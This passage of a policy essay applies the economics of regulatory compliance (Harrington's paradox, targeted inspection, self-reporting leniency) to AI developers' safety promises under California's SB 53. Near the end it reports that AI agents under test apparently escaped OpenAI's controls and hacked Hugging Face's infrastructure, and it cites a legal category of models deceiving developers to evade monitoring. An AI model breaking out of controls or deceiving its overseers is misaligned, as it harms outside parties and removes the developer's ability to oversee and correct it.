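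A fine based on revenue avoids this problem. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of yearly sales, equals about 1.6 weeks of revenue for a company of any size. A 10% chance of paying it therefore has an expected cost of about 16% of a week's revenue, which is more than the assumed cost of the delay. California considered something similar in SB 1047, which would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of a model's computing. For a model that used $100 million of computing, the cap would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53.

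Taking away a company's profits from a breach, as California is trying to do in its lawsuit, does little to deter breaches that are unlikely to be caught. If a company gains $960,000 from breaking a promise and has a 10% chance of losing that gain, it still comes out $864,000 ahead on average. To deter it, the state would need to add a penalty or catch nearly every breach.

These estimates cover only official penalties. On that basis, the paradox's second premise looks right for a burdensome promise that a company can break without hurting anyone. Outsiders may not notice the breach, California has made little visible use of SB 53, and the law's $1 million maximum penalty is small for a large developer. The premise looks doubtful for conduct that leads to a serious public incident. An assessor who used SB 53's maximum for that kind of breach would badly underestimate what OpenAI now stands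 to lose in California.

### When it pays to promise less

Stronger enforcement can also change which promises companies make. Suppose a company gains b from making a promise, for instance by pleasing customers or reassuring officials. If it maximizes profit, it will then either keep the promise at a cost of c or break it at an expected cost of pF, whichever is cheaper. If the company can't rewrite the promise, it should make it only when b is greater than the smaller cost.

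Suppose the company that would lose $960,000 by waiting a week gains $300,000 from promising to finish its tests. If the expected penalty for breaking the promise is $100,000, it makes the promise and breaks it. If the chance of punishment rises from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty rises to $500,000, which is more than the promise is worth, so the company doesn't make it. The public is no safer, although it is no longer misled, and the company's compliance rate improves because one broken promise is no longer counted.

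A developer has an incentive to promise less when a promise is hard to keep, outsiders can easily see a breach, and the promise earns little goodwill. A numerical deadline is riskier for a developer than a pledge to act "as appropriate". OpenAI could avoid future complaints about missing tiers either by publishing them or by deleting them from its framework and explaining why.

A company that can easily rewrite its promises has less need to be cautious about what it promises, since it can gain goodwill now and weaken the text later. SB 53 makes this slightly harder by requiring a published justification for any material change, but it doesn't require the justification to be good.

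The law does set a minimum, since a large developer's framework must cover all ten subjects. How much that minimum constrains developers depends on how much detail California requires, and *Trust but Verify* lists this among the choices the state still has to make. If a few general sentences on each subject are enough, the legally safest framework for a company will be one so vague that hardly anyone could prove the company had broken it.

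## Does targeted inspection explain compliance?

California can fine a large AI developer at most $1 million for each breach of its safety framework, which may be much less than the developer would lose by delaying a release. Pollution regulators often have similar caps on their fines, and Harrington designed his explanation of the paradox for such regulators. He showed that a regulator can get more compliance from small fines if it keeps track of which firms it has caught and treats them more strictly until they comply. Economists call the extra compliance "enforcement leverage".

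### Two groups of firms

In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group 1 and a strict group 2. It inspects group 1 firms with probability p1 and fines violators F1. Group 2 firms face a higher inspection probability, p2, and a higher fine, F2. If an inspector catches a group 1 firm violating, the regulator moves it to group 2. The firm can return only if an inspector later finds it complying, and then with probability u.

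Cason and Gangadharan used these values when they tested the model in a laboratory:

| | Group 1 (lenient) | Group 2 (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine | $50 | $300 |
| Expected fine for violating | $10 | $150 |
| How a firm leaves | An inspector catches it violating | An inspector finds it complying (90% chance of return) |

Suppose complying would cost a firm $200 a period. Under Becker's rule, it would violate in both groups, because the expected fine is never more than $150. But a firm that violates in group 2 also gives up its chance of returning to group 1, so it has to take the value of that chance into account.

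A firm whose costs make it indifferent between complying and violating in group 2 is no better off there than if it violated forever, which would cost it $150 a period. In group 1 it would pay only $10 a period, a saving of $140. The firm has an 80% chance of not being caught by an inspector, in which case the saving continues into the next period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now, so each period's saving is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times the one before. In total, the savings are worth $140 ÷ (1 − 0.72) = $500.

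A firm that complies in group 2 has a 45% chance of leaving it (a 50% chance of inspection times a 90% chance of return). The $500 benefit starts a period later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the chance is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × $500 = $202.50. Adding the $150 expected fine gives a threshold of $352.50, so the firm with a cost of $200 complies in group 2 even though its cost exceeds the expected fine.

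In general, a firm complies in group 2 if

c ≤ p2F2 + δ·p2·u·(p2F2 − p1F1) / (1 − δ(1 − p1))

The first term is Becker's expected penalty and the second is the leverage.

The leverage doesn't work in group 1, where a firm complies only if its cost is at most p1F1, or $10 in the example. By complying there, the firm would pay $200 now to avoid a one-in-five chance of being moved to group 2, where complying would also cost $200 a period. It does better to violate in group 1 and comply only after an inspector catches it. Friesen (2001) makes the same point in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, that group 2 is no threat to a firm that always complies.

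Firms whose costs are between $10 and $352.50 therefore violate while their record is clean and comply while it is bad. Firms with lower costs always comply, and firms with higher costs never do.

### Leverage or high compliance, but not both

A firm that behaves this way complies only while it is in group 2. Over a long period, it spends p1 / (p1 + p2u) of its time there, which in the example is 0.2 ÷ 0.65, or about 31%. That is a gain for the regulator, since without leverage the firm would never comply. But it falls short of what Harrington set out to explain, which was why polluters seemed to comply most of the time.

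The regulator could keep firms in group 2 longer by making it harder to leave, but this would weaken their reason to comply. If a firm complies for a share Z of the time, its average compliance cost is Z × c per period. If it instead stayed in group 2 and always violated, it would pay an average of p2F2 per period in fines. Even a perfectly patient firm will comply in group 2 only if Z × c is no greater than p2F2, so the highest compliance cost at which leverage can induce compliance is p2F2 / Z.

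This limit is a little over three times the expected fine in group 2 for a firm that complies 31% of the time, but only 1.11 times for a firm that complies 90% of the time. Harrington's model can explain why a firm sometimes complies when compliance costs far more than the expected fine, or why it nearly always complies when compliance costs slightly more. It can't explain why a firm nearly always complies when compliance costs far more. Friesen notes that if the regulator wants full compliance, targeting has no advantage over inspecting every firm at the same rate.

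The model is more convincing about why the fines regulators collect look so small. Heyes points out that if F1, the fine in group 1, is zero, a regulator can induce compliance without ever collecting a penalty. It moves group 1 violators to group 2 without fining them, and firms in group 2 comply because the threatened penalty there is serious. An economist who looked only at the fines collected would put the expected penalty at zero and struggle to explain why firms comply. Norway's practice of sending a warning letter before any punishment has a similar effect.

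An assessor should therefore look for the penalty that a repeat offender would face, even if no firm has incurred it recently. The assessor should not assume that such a penalty exists because firms are complying, since compliance is what the theory is supposed to explain.

### What students did

Cason and Gangadharan put 114 Purdue undergraduates in the position of Harrington's firm. Each student made 61 choices between complying and violating, spread over seven combinations of compliance cost and u. After each period, the same combination had a 90% chance of continuing, which served as the discount factor. The students earned a median of $12.75.

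In group 1, the students mostly did what the model predicts. At a compliance cost of 200 experimental dollars and u = 90%, they violated 89% of the time. Their behaviour in group 2 was further from the prediction:

| Compliance cost | Violations in group 2 when u = 10% (predicted) | Violations in group 2 when u = 90% (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| 200 | 49% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
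| 375 | 81% (100%) | 64% (100%) |

The middle row is the direct test of leverage. When u is 10%, the threshold is 172.50, so a student with a cost of 200 should always violate. When u is 90%, the threshold is 352.50, and the same student should always comply. Violations actually fell from 49% to 37%, so leverage changed about one choice in eight, while the model predicts it would change all of them. The effect was somewhat larger among students who had already been through several treatments.

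At a cost of 200, easier escape also lowered students' overall compliance, from 42% of all choices when u was 10% to 30% when u was 90%. When group 2 was hard to leave, students violated more often while in it, but they spent much more time there and still complied far more often than in group 1. The starting group was random and the sequences were short, so these figures aren't long-run averages. They still suggest that a regulator who cares about overall compliance shouldn't make group 2 too easy to leave.

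The students also made plain mistakes. In one treatment, complying cost only 7, so violating never paid, yet they still violated about 17% of the time. Cason and Gangadharan found that a model in which people usually pick the more profitable option, and make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more, predicted every violation rate to within 14 percentage points. The cheapest version of Harrington's scheme saves on inspections by making compliance in group 2 only barely worthwhile, so people who make mistakes would comply there only about half the time.

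Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller that got similar results with neutral labels ("Option A" and "Option B") in place of "comply" and "violate". Students complied 12% of the time in group 1 and 75% in group 2. So the result probably doesn't depend on the wording. It's harder to say whether it carries over to a company, where lawyers and managers decide together and the stakes are much higher.

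### What plants did

Harrington's explanation needs regulators to treat past violators more strictly, and there is good evidence that they do. Helland (1998), in *The Enforcement Of Pollution Control Laws*, found that regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for about three months after a violation, though the local economy also influenced inspections. But if the extra inspections end after three months whatever the mill does, they don't create the incentive Harrington describes, which is that a mill can end the stricter treatment sooner by complying.

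Under the Clean Air Act, leaving the targeted group does depend on what the plant does. The Environmental Protection Agency classifies plants with serious or repeated violations as high priority violators, and a plant must resolve every outstanding violation to leave the category. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated this system's effects. A 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues describes a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and a pipeline leaked benzene. When the refinery had another minor release in 2012, the regulator doubled the fine because of its status. The refinery made two investments in pollution control and left the category in 2013.

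The draft covers more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013:

| In an average quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8% | 23% | 40% |
| Average fine, including plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance that the regulator records a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

Blundell and colleagues used plants' responses to these differences to estimate what inspections, fines and priority status cost the plants. They then simulated a regulator that ignored plants' records. In the published version, pollution damages rose by 164% if the regulator collected the same total in fines. To hold damages constant, it had to collect 519% more in fines.

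These effects are very large and are probably the best evidence that leverage matters outside the laboratory. But they come from a simulation in which plants respond only to costs that follow from regulation. By the draft's estimate, priority status itself costs a plant the equivalent of a $10,900 fine per quarter, on top of actual fines and inspections. According to the draft, some of that cost may come from damage to the plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours. So part of the effect attributed to targeted inspection may be due to fear of bad publicity.

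The last row of the table fits poorly with Harrington's simplest model, in which firms with clean records violate and firms with bad records comply. In the EPA's data, high priority violators had new violations about 30 times as often as plants in compliance, but only about five times as many inspections. This is probably because compliance costs differ between plants. Plants with high costs get into the strict group and keep violating there, while many plants with low costs never enter it.

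Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objected that the model's results don't necessarily hold without those assumptions. A regulator that doesn't know a firm's cost may set the strict group's penalty too low to change the firm's behavior, or waste inspections on a firm that would have complied anyway.

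### Two tests closer to an experiment

Florida provides a cleaner test because the pressure to change enforcement came from outside the state. In 2012 the EPA found that Florida's penalties for high priority violations were inadequate. Florida then raised those penalties substantially but treated plants without such violations much as before. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell 2019) compared Florida's manufacturing plants with plants in nearby states. Compliance improved among all groups of Florida plants, including those that faced no immediate increase in penalties, and emissions fell by roughly 31%. The plants with the highest expected compliance costs improved most.

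We would expect this if plants were trying to stay out of the strict group. The effect is stronger than Harrington's two-group model predicts, since raising F2 in that model has no effect on firms in group 1. The Clean Air Act also has a middle category, the regular violators, who could avoid the higher penalties by fixing their problems before they became priorities. But managers may have concluded that Florida had become tougher in general, as paper mills seem to have done when a neighbour paid a fine. Blundell acknowledges that the results don't rule out other theories.

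Norway's environmental agency used random assignment, so differences between firms couldn't explain the results. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, found that announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, but that firms complied substantially better after an audit. Telle attributes the first result to the agency's heavy use of warnings. A higher chance of being caught does little to deter a firm if the first offence earns only a warning.

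Both results fit Harrington's model with F1 close to zero, because firms would ignore the threat of inspection until an inspector caught them. But the second result may instead reflect firms learning how to comply, since auditors often explain the rules and suggest technical solutions. An experiment that also varied what happened to repeat offenders could distinguish between these explanations.

### Is a bad record the best reason to inspect?

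If targeting does give regulators leverage, they might get more of it by changing how firms enter the strict group. Friesen proposes moving firms there at random, while still letting them out only when an inspector finds them complying. The regulator then needs no inspections in group 1, the lenient group.

In the earlier example, the regulator inspects about 29 of every 100 firms per period. Under Friesen's scheme, it could move about 22% of group 1 firms into group 2 at random each period, inspect half of group 2, and release every firm it found complying. A firm with a cost of $200 would still comply 31% of the time, but the regulator would inspect only about 15 of every 100 firms. The scheme can't achieve very high compliance or overcome very high costs, and many people would think it unfair to send an innocent firm to the strict group.

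Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, question targeting for another reason. They studied 1,001 large industrial water polluters in the United States and called a polluter a frequent violator if it had at least four months of serious violations over about seven years. Regulators fined frequent violators about six times as much per violation as other polluters, but an additional sanction prevented ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators.

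Threatening to fine a company takes little effort unless the regulator has to follow through, which requires staff time, legal work and political capital. If a firm breaks the rules every month, the regulator must keep spending these resources. If it rarely breaks them, the threat can deter it for years with almost no further effort.

The objections from Friesen and from Shimshack and Ward are mainly about what regulators should do, so they don't refute Harrington's account of why firms comply. But Shimshack and Ward's data weaken it somewhat. Relative to how often they violated, infrequent violators responded about twice as strongly as frequent violators to a higher expected penalty. If most of the compliance that needs explaining comes from firms with good records, ordinary fear of fines may explain more of it than a desire to escape the strict group does.

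Regulators can also target inspections using the records of all the plants a company owns. Texas scores each plant on its own record and each owner on the record of all its plants. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, used data on 7,379 plants to simulate extra inspections for companies that own several. In the simulations, targeting plants with bad records reduced the harm from pollution, as the regulator perceived it, by 55.3% compared with inspecting without regard to record, while targeting owners with bad records reduced it by 76.2%.

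Most of the benefit came from deterrence, because owners knew that a violation at one plant would bring inspectors to their others. Much less came from the regulator learning where to look. A similar scheme would deter violations only if the regulator committed to its policy in advance and owners believed it.

### Turning a blind eye on purpose

Heyes and Rickman, who named the paradox, suggested that a regulator might be able to influence a company without waiting for it to build up a compliance record. Most companies have to follow several rules, or the same rule at several plants. The regulator can overlook violations of one rule if the company complies with another, an arrangement they called regulatory dealing.

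Heyes gives an example in which a company must follow two rules. Each costs 15 to follow, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator catches and fines every violation, the company breaks both rules and pays 20. Now suppose the regulator offers to ignore one violation if the company follows the other rule. The company accepts, because following one rule costs 15 and the fines would cost 20, and its compliance rises from zero to half.

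The deal reduces compliance if each rule costs the company less than 10 to follow, because the company would have followed both rules under strict enforcement and the deal lets it drop one. A regulator that doesn't know the costs has to guess which kind of company it is dealing with.

Heyes argues that lawsuits by private citizens can undermine both dealing and Harrington's scheme. In both, the regulator overlooks some violations to reward a firm for complying elsewhere or for keeping a clean record. If an environmental group sues over those violations, the firm loses that reward, and compliance may get worse.

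Dealing can explain a higher compliance rate than Harrington's example can, but the same arithmetic applies. A company with ten rules would follow nine of them only if doing so cost no more than ten maximum fines, so following each rule could cost at most 1.11 times the maximum fine. Dealing is also hard to recognise from outside, because a company that follows some rules and breaks others may have an understanding with its regulator or may just be following the cheap ones.

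### Where is the strict group for AI developers?

To apply Harrington's model to AI, we have to identify somebody who keeps track of which developers have broken their promises, treats those developers worse, and stops when they improve. In the formula, if F2 is zero, the threshold is also zero, so being in the strict group gives a developer no reason to do anything costly. If p1 is zero, no developer ever enters the strict group.

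Counting only official penalties, F2 was close to zero when companies published their frameworks for the Paris summit and when Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Targeted government inspection therefore can't explain those decisions, unless the companies were preparing for a regulator they expected to face later.

SB 53 has made F2 positive. Suppose California used it as effectively as Harrington's model allows. The attorney general would not fine a first breach, but would then check the offender every period, fine it the full $1 million for each further breach, and return it to the lenient group as soon as it complied. Then F1 is zero, and p2 and u are both 1. If p1 is 20% and δ is 0.9, the threshold is $1 million + 0.9 × $1 million ÷ 0.28, or about $4.2 million per period.

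With leverage, a $1 million fine would thus deter as much as a $4.2 million fine would without it. If delaying a release by a week costs a developer 10% of a week's revenue, a $1 million fine that is sure to be imposed is enough to make a company with yearly revenue of up to about $520 million wait. With leverage, the same fine would be enough for a company with up to about $2.2 billion. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $19 million by waiting, so it would still break its promise.

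Even the smaller developers would comply only one period in six, while they were in the strict group. To get 90% compliance, California would have to keep them there so long that the threshold fell to about $1.1 million at most. If developers keep costly promises nearly all the time, a $1 million fine can't be the reason, however the state uses it.

Other penalties could be larger. Federal officials can already hold up a release for reasons unrelated to a developer's promises, and they could examine developers with bad records for longer. In the same example, the threshold is always about 4.2 times F2, so an extra review that cost the $10 billion company about $4.5 million would be enough to make it keep a $19 million promise while it was in the strict group.

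Governments have paid more attention to some developers after hacks by AI agents. California sued OpenAI, and European officials are reportedly planning investigations. This resembles a move into group 2, but it was triggered by harmful incidents rather than broken promises. It also offers no obvious way out, because a lawsuit over past conduct doesn't end if the company behaves well later. The lawsuit punishes the first offence, which may deter developers, but not through leverage.

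SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for first and repeat offenders, although the attorney general could seek a larger penalty within that limit for a second violation. The vetoed SB 1047 distinguished a first violation from later ones.

Watchdogs may already watch past offenders more closely. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments in February 2026 and again in September. The first case may have made the group more suspicious of OpenAI, but OpenAI is also one of the most prominent developers and publishes a lot that outsiders can check. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to compare how scrutiny of a developer changed after a documented breach with scrutiny of a similar developer that had no breach. Either way, a watchdog adds to F2 mostly through bad publicity.

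Customers could also create a strict group. A bank that uses a developer's models might demand an outside audit after the developer breaks a commitment, then drop the demand once the developer passes. There is little public evidence on whether customers do this, and many may never hear about a missing risk tier.

If someone did sort developers by their record, a developer could weaken its framework, keep the weaker promise and ask for lenient treatment, a problem that pollution inspectors don't have. The checker would have to count "withdrawn or rewritten" as a reason to keep a developer under close watch, at least until the developer had explained why the new text was no less safe.

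The checker would also have to decide which breaches are serious enough to matter, and this choice can affect how much harm is done. In 2014 the EPA revised its criteria for severe violations of the Clean Air Act. Salimgarieva and Blundell (2025), in *Enforcing Regulation When Violations Are Heterogeneous*, found that emissions fell more in the states most affected by the revision. They estimate that the revision reduced the damage from industrial air pollution by 2.5%, or $2.4 billion a year. If a late system card and an unprotected dangerous model both send a developer to the strict group, a developer already there for a late card has less reason to protect a dangerous model.

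Regulatory dealing might suit California better than a formal strict group, because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. For example, he could quietly overlook a missing risk tier if OpenAI improved the security of its test environments. But the deal wouldn't bind other states. If Florida or New York sued over the same breach, OpenAI would have less reason to keep its side of the bargain. There is no public sign of such a deal, and a developer could publish its reports but neglect its security without having made one.

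None of this would help enforce promises that developers can break in secret, such as a promise to run a particular internal test. For these, p1 is close to zero, so a developer could break them for years and keep a clean record. Friesen's random scheme is more promising because it doesn't depend on catching anyone first. Only about twenty companies have signed up to the Seoul commitments, so a regulator could pick a few at random each year and keep examining each one's internal records until the company showed that it had run its tests. The regulator would need legal access to those records and people who could understand them. California currently has to start with a subpoena.

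## Does leniency for self-reporting explain compliance?

Outsiders can also learn about a breach from the company that committed it. A regulator can encourage companies to report their own breaches by punishing them less when they do. Self-reporting leniency is the second of the three main explanations of the Harrington paradox, and it implies that firms may comply more when the fine for a violation is lower.

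### Why a firm would confess

Suppose the fine for a violation is $1,000 and inspectors catch one violator in ten, so the expected penalty is $100. The regulator offers to charge only $99 if a firm reports its violation before an inspector finds it. A firm that cares only about its expected costs will take the offer.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed schemes of this kind in 1994, as Stafford explains in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (2008). The offer of leniency barely changes the decision to violate. With or without it, a firm that could comply for $80 does so, and one that would have to spend $120 violates. But the regulator no longer needs to inspect the firms that confess. If 300 out of 1,000 firms violate and confess, it can inspect 10% of the other 700, making 70 visits instead of 100.

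Robert Innes later pointed out two more benefits. Firms that confess always clean up the damage, while silent violators do so only if an inspector finds them. Firms also waste less effort hiding what they did.

This theory explains why firms confess, but it can't explain the Harrington paradox, because the offer doesn't lead any more firms to comply. An offer that is too generous would reduce compliance. If confessing cost only $20, the firm that could comply for $80 would violate and confess instead.

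### How a lower fine can reduce pollution

In *Truth or consequences* (1999), Livernois and McKenna proposed an explanation that adds two assumptions to Becker's model. Firms must report whether they are complying, and the regulator can make a violator comply once it knows about the violation.

A hypothetical factory has a broken filter that would cost $60 to repair. The factory has to file a report, which has a 10% chance of being audited. The penalty for lying is $1,000, on top of any fine for the pollution. If the regulator learns about the broken filter, it orders the factory to repair it.

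| What the factory does | Average cost if the pollution fine is $200 | Average cost if there is no pollution fine |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the violation and repairs the filter | $260 | $60 |
| Lies | 10% × ($200 + $1,000 + $60) = $126 | 10% × ($1,000 + $60) = $106 |

With the $200 fine, the factory lies and will probably keep polluting. Without it, the factory tells the truth and repairs the filter.

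Abolishing the fine for a broken filter can raise compliance even if it makes factories take less care of their filters. Heyes argued in 1996 that lower fines for firms that own up can make them less careful. Suppose that 10 of 100 factories have a broken filter in January under the $200 fine. An audit catches one, which makes the repair within a month, and the other nine pollute all year. The factories as a group are in compliance 91% of the time. If abolishing the fine doubles the number of broken filters to 20, but every factory confesses and makes the repair within a month, they are in compliance 98% of the time.

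Livernois and McKenna's 1996 draft concludes that lower fines produce higher compliance "under plausible conditions", and that a fine of zero minimizes the cost of holding total pollution to a given level. The argument needs four things:

- a duty to report, so that a firm can't just say nothing;
- a penalty for lying;
- audits that catch some of the lies;
- the power to order a violator to correct the problem.

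The penalty for lying has to be substantial. If there is no fine for the violation itself, a firm will confess and make the repair only if

c ≤ p × L / (1 − p)

where c is the cost of the repair, p is the chance that an audit exposes a lie, and L is the penalty for lying. In the example the limit is about $111. This is close to Becker's rule, with the penalty for lying in place of the fine for polluting. So the theory can explain why firms comply when pollution fines are tiny, but it can't explain why they would make expensive repairs when the penalty for lying is tiny too.

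### How honest were Norwegian importers?

Telle's Norwegian experiment, which found that firms complied better after an audit, also tested whether firms reported their violations honestly. In 2007 Norway's environmental agency began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in imported products such as toys and electronics. It had mostly ignored these rules before and knew little about which of roughly 2,000 importers were breaking them.

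The agency chose firms at random within groups based on their size and type of business. It sent officials to some firms, and asked others to fill in the same form themselves and post it back. Between 2008 and 2010 it completed 114 on-site audits and 420 self-audits. It had also sent a random selection of firms a letter announcing that audits would become more frequent.

| Group of firms | Share with at least one violation |
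|---|---|
| On-site audits | 54% |
| Self-audits | 30% |
| Audited the year before | 26% |
| Not audited the year before | 41% |
| Received the letter | 41% |
| Did not receive the letter | 33% |

Because the agency assigned the audits at random, firms in the first two rows should have been breaking the rules about equally often. If 54% of the self-auditing firms were in violation and only 30% admitted it, then about 44% of the violators reported nothing wrong. Some of them may not have understood the rules, and officials may have noticed different kinds of violations than firms reported. Telle nonetheless considers this clear evidence of evasion and warns that relying on self-reports could undermine compliance.

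More than half of the violators confessed. Norway warns violators before punishing them, which is close to what Livernois and McKenna recommend, but the experiment can't show whether this leniency made firms more honest, because every firm faced the same policy. To test that, the agency would have had to randomly vary the penalty for confessed violations.

The lower violation rate after an audit is somewhat better evidence for the theory. An on-site audit cut the chance of a violation the next year by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit cut it by 12. Perhaps the agency made firms fix the violations they had admitted. But about four in five audits in the study were self-audits, so some firms may have learned what not to report.

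The letter had no detectable effect, since the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Telle adds that a firm expecting a second chance has reason to put off learning the rules until an auditor arrives.

### What American firms confess to

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced a leniency scheme, the Audit Policy, in 1995. Stafford lists nine conditions a firm must meet for the EPA to waive the whole punitive part of a penalty. For instance, the firm must discover the violation through its own audit or a similar routine, disclose it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. The EPA won't waive the penalty if the violation did serious harm, if it is a repeat, or if the firm disclosed it only after the EPA announced an investigation.

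The firm must still pay back whatever it saved by violating. Otherwise it could skip a year of required tests, confess and keep the savings.

The EPA gave the leniency it had promised, waiving the whole penalty for 97% of the disclosures with available data between 2001 and 2005. Yet only about 1,500 of the 1.1 million facilities it regulated disclosed a violation in 2005. Even if just 5% of facilities had a violation to disclose, fewer than 3% of those did so.

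Firms also disclosed mostly minor violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico studied disclosures from the 1990s and found that most concerned reporting and record-keeping. They speculated that some firms were confessing to small violations to cover up others. Stafford found that firms that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later, so this could work.

Stafford's 2008 model distinguishes accidental violations, such as a leaking tank, from deliberate ones, such as sending hazardous waste to an ordinary landfill. If regulators go easier on firms that confess, firms look harder for leaks and report more of them. But a firm that has earned lighter inspection by reporting a leak can also dump waste with less risk. Leniency can make deliberate violations rarer or more common, depending on the circumstances.

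There is little sign that the federal policy improved compliance overall. Stafford compared violations of hazardous-waste rules before and after the policy began and found no significant effect, although similar state policies may have helped. An assessor who counts self-reported violations should therefore check how serious they are and whether the firm's overall conduct improved.

Looking for its own violations can be risky for a firm. Friesen assumed in a 2006 model that an inspector is more likely to find a violation if the firm has already audited itself, presumably because the audit leaves records. An AI developer that tests its models thoroughly and records every failure has the same problem, because a prosecutor can later demand those records.

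### What AI developers have admitted

Before 2026, a developer that admitted breaking its own safety framework faced no fine for the breach, the most lenient treatment possible. But no law required it to report the breach, no official audited its claims, and no regulator could order it to resume following its framework. Livernois and McKenna's theory therefore can't explain the promises that developers kept in 2024 and 2025.

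Anthropic admitted some lapses anyway. In its first review of its own compliance, it found the three-day delay that it disclosed in October 2024, along with a few other shortfalls. It had been unclear about how to record changes to its tests, and its models might have performed slightly better in some tests if it had used standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

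The problem with the techniques may be the most important, because a test that underestimates a model could miss a dangerous ability. It is also the one outsiders were least likely to discover, so Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it.

In the theory, a factory that admits a violation has to return to the standard. Anthropic instead lengthened the testing interval it had admitted missing, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the change. If a developer can loosen a rule after reporting that it broke it, self-reporting need not improve its conduct.

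Developers have been less forthcoming about more serious accusations. When the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released models without required safeguards or risk tiers, OpenAI denied breaking its commitments. So developers, like the American firms in the 1990s, seem to volunteer small procedural lapses more readily than large ones. But without audits, we can't tell whether they had any large ones to report.

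### What California requires developers to report

SB 53 created a duty to report, but only for what it calls a critical safety incident. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering one. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has to alert an authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
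- A catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

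Breaking a safety framework isn't on the list of incidents that developers must report. A developer could skip half of its promised tests and have no incident to report, as long as nothing went badly wrong. Lying about the tests could be illegal, but that wouldn't require the developer to announce the breach.

The state keeps incident reports confidential, which makes reporting less embarrassing. But SB 53 doesn't guarantee a smaller fine to a developer that reports itself, and a report could give the attorney general evidence that the developer had broken its framework.

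The penalty for lying is also modest, because SB 53's $1 million cap covers false statements. Suppose California waived the fine for any breach a developer admitted, could order the developer to correct it, and had a 10% chance of exposing a lie. The developer would then confess only if the correction cost less than about $111,000. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost the smallest company covered by SB 53's main duties $960,000. To avoid that delay, the company would lie unless the chance of exposure reached 49%.

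California can't quickly order a correction either. The attorney general has to ask a court for one, which could take years, and a developer can often change its framework in the meantime.

### Employees who could contradict the company

Lying is riskier for a company if its own staff might expose it. SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, including when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and send them monthly updates on any investigation.

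The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a promised test never took place might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

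Even so, a safety team is the group most likely to know about a skipped safety test. If protecting its members raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%, the most a developer would spend on a correction rather than lie would rise from $111,000 to about $429,000. That is a big improvement, but still less than the cost of the week's delay. A company can also lower the chance of exposure again by letting fewer employees see the relevant documents. Anthropic restricted access to its unredacted risk reports in this way, though not necessarily for this reason.

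### OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026

The best-known disclosure by an AI developer is OpenAI's announcement that AI agents it was testing had hacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of its infrastructure. According to The Record, it had told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. Forlini (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the intrusion in their own systems on the weekend of July 18. On July 21, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

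According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. If OpenAI's account is right, it didn't hide the incident during those weeks, but it couldn't have reported it either. A duty to report does little good if a company's monitoring is too poor to detect incidents.

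No disclosure rule applied. Pho reports that California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's first three categories of reportable incident require physical injury or catastrophic harm, and there are no reports of either. The fourth is harder to apply because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but during a test. Other lawmakers might leave the same gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a draft bill, dated three days before Hugging Face's announcement, that would require reports of certain serious incidents only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

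OpenAI thus revealed its role without a legal duty, but it may have expected the truth to come out anyway. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company had already suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). If discovery after a cover-up would have hurt OpenAI twice as much as confessing, then confessing was the less harmful choice if the chance of discovery was above 50%. A chance that high isn't far-fetched, since the police had been informed and Hugging Face was investigating.

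### Did disclosure pay?

OpenAI got some goodwill from the victim, Hugging Face, whose chief executive said after a day of working with OpenAI that he strongly believed it had had no malicious intent. Other AI executives were less forgiving and within days were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review, according to Fortune (2026).

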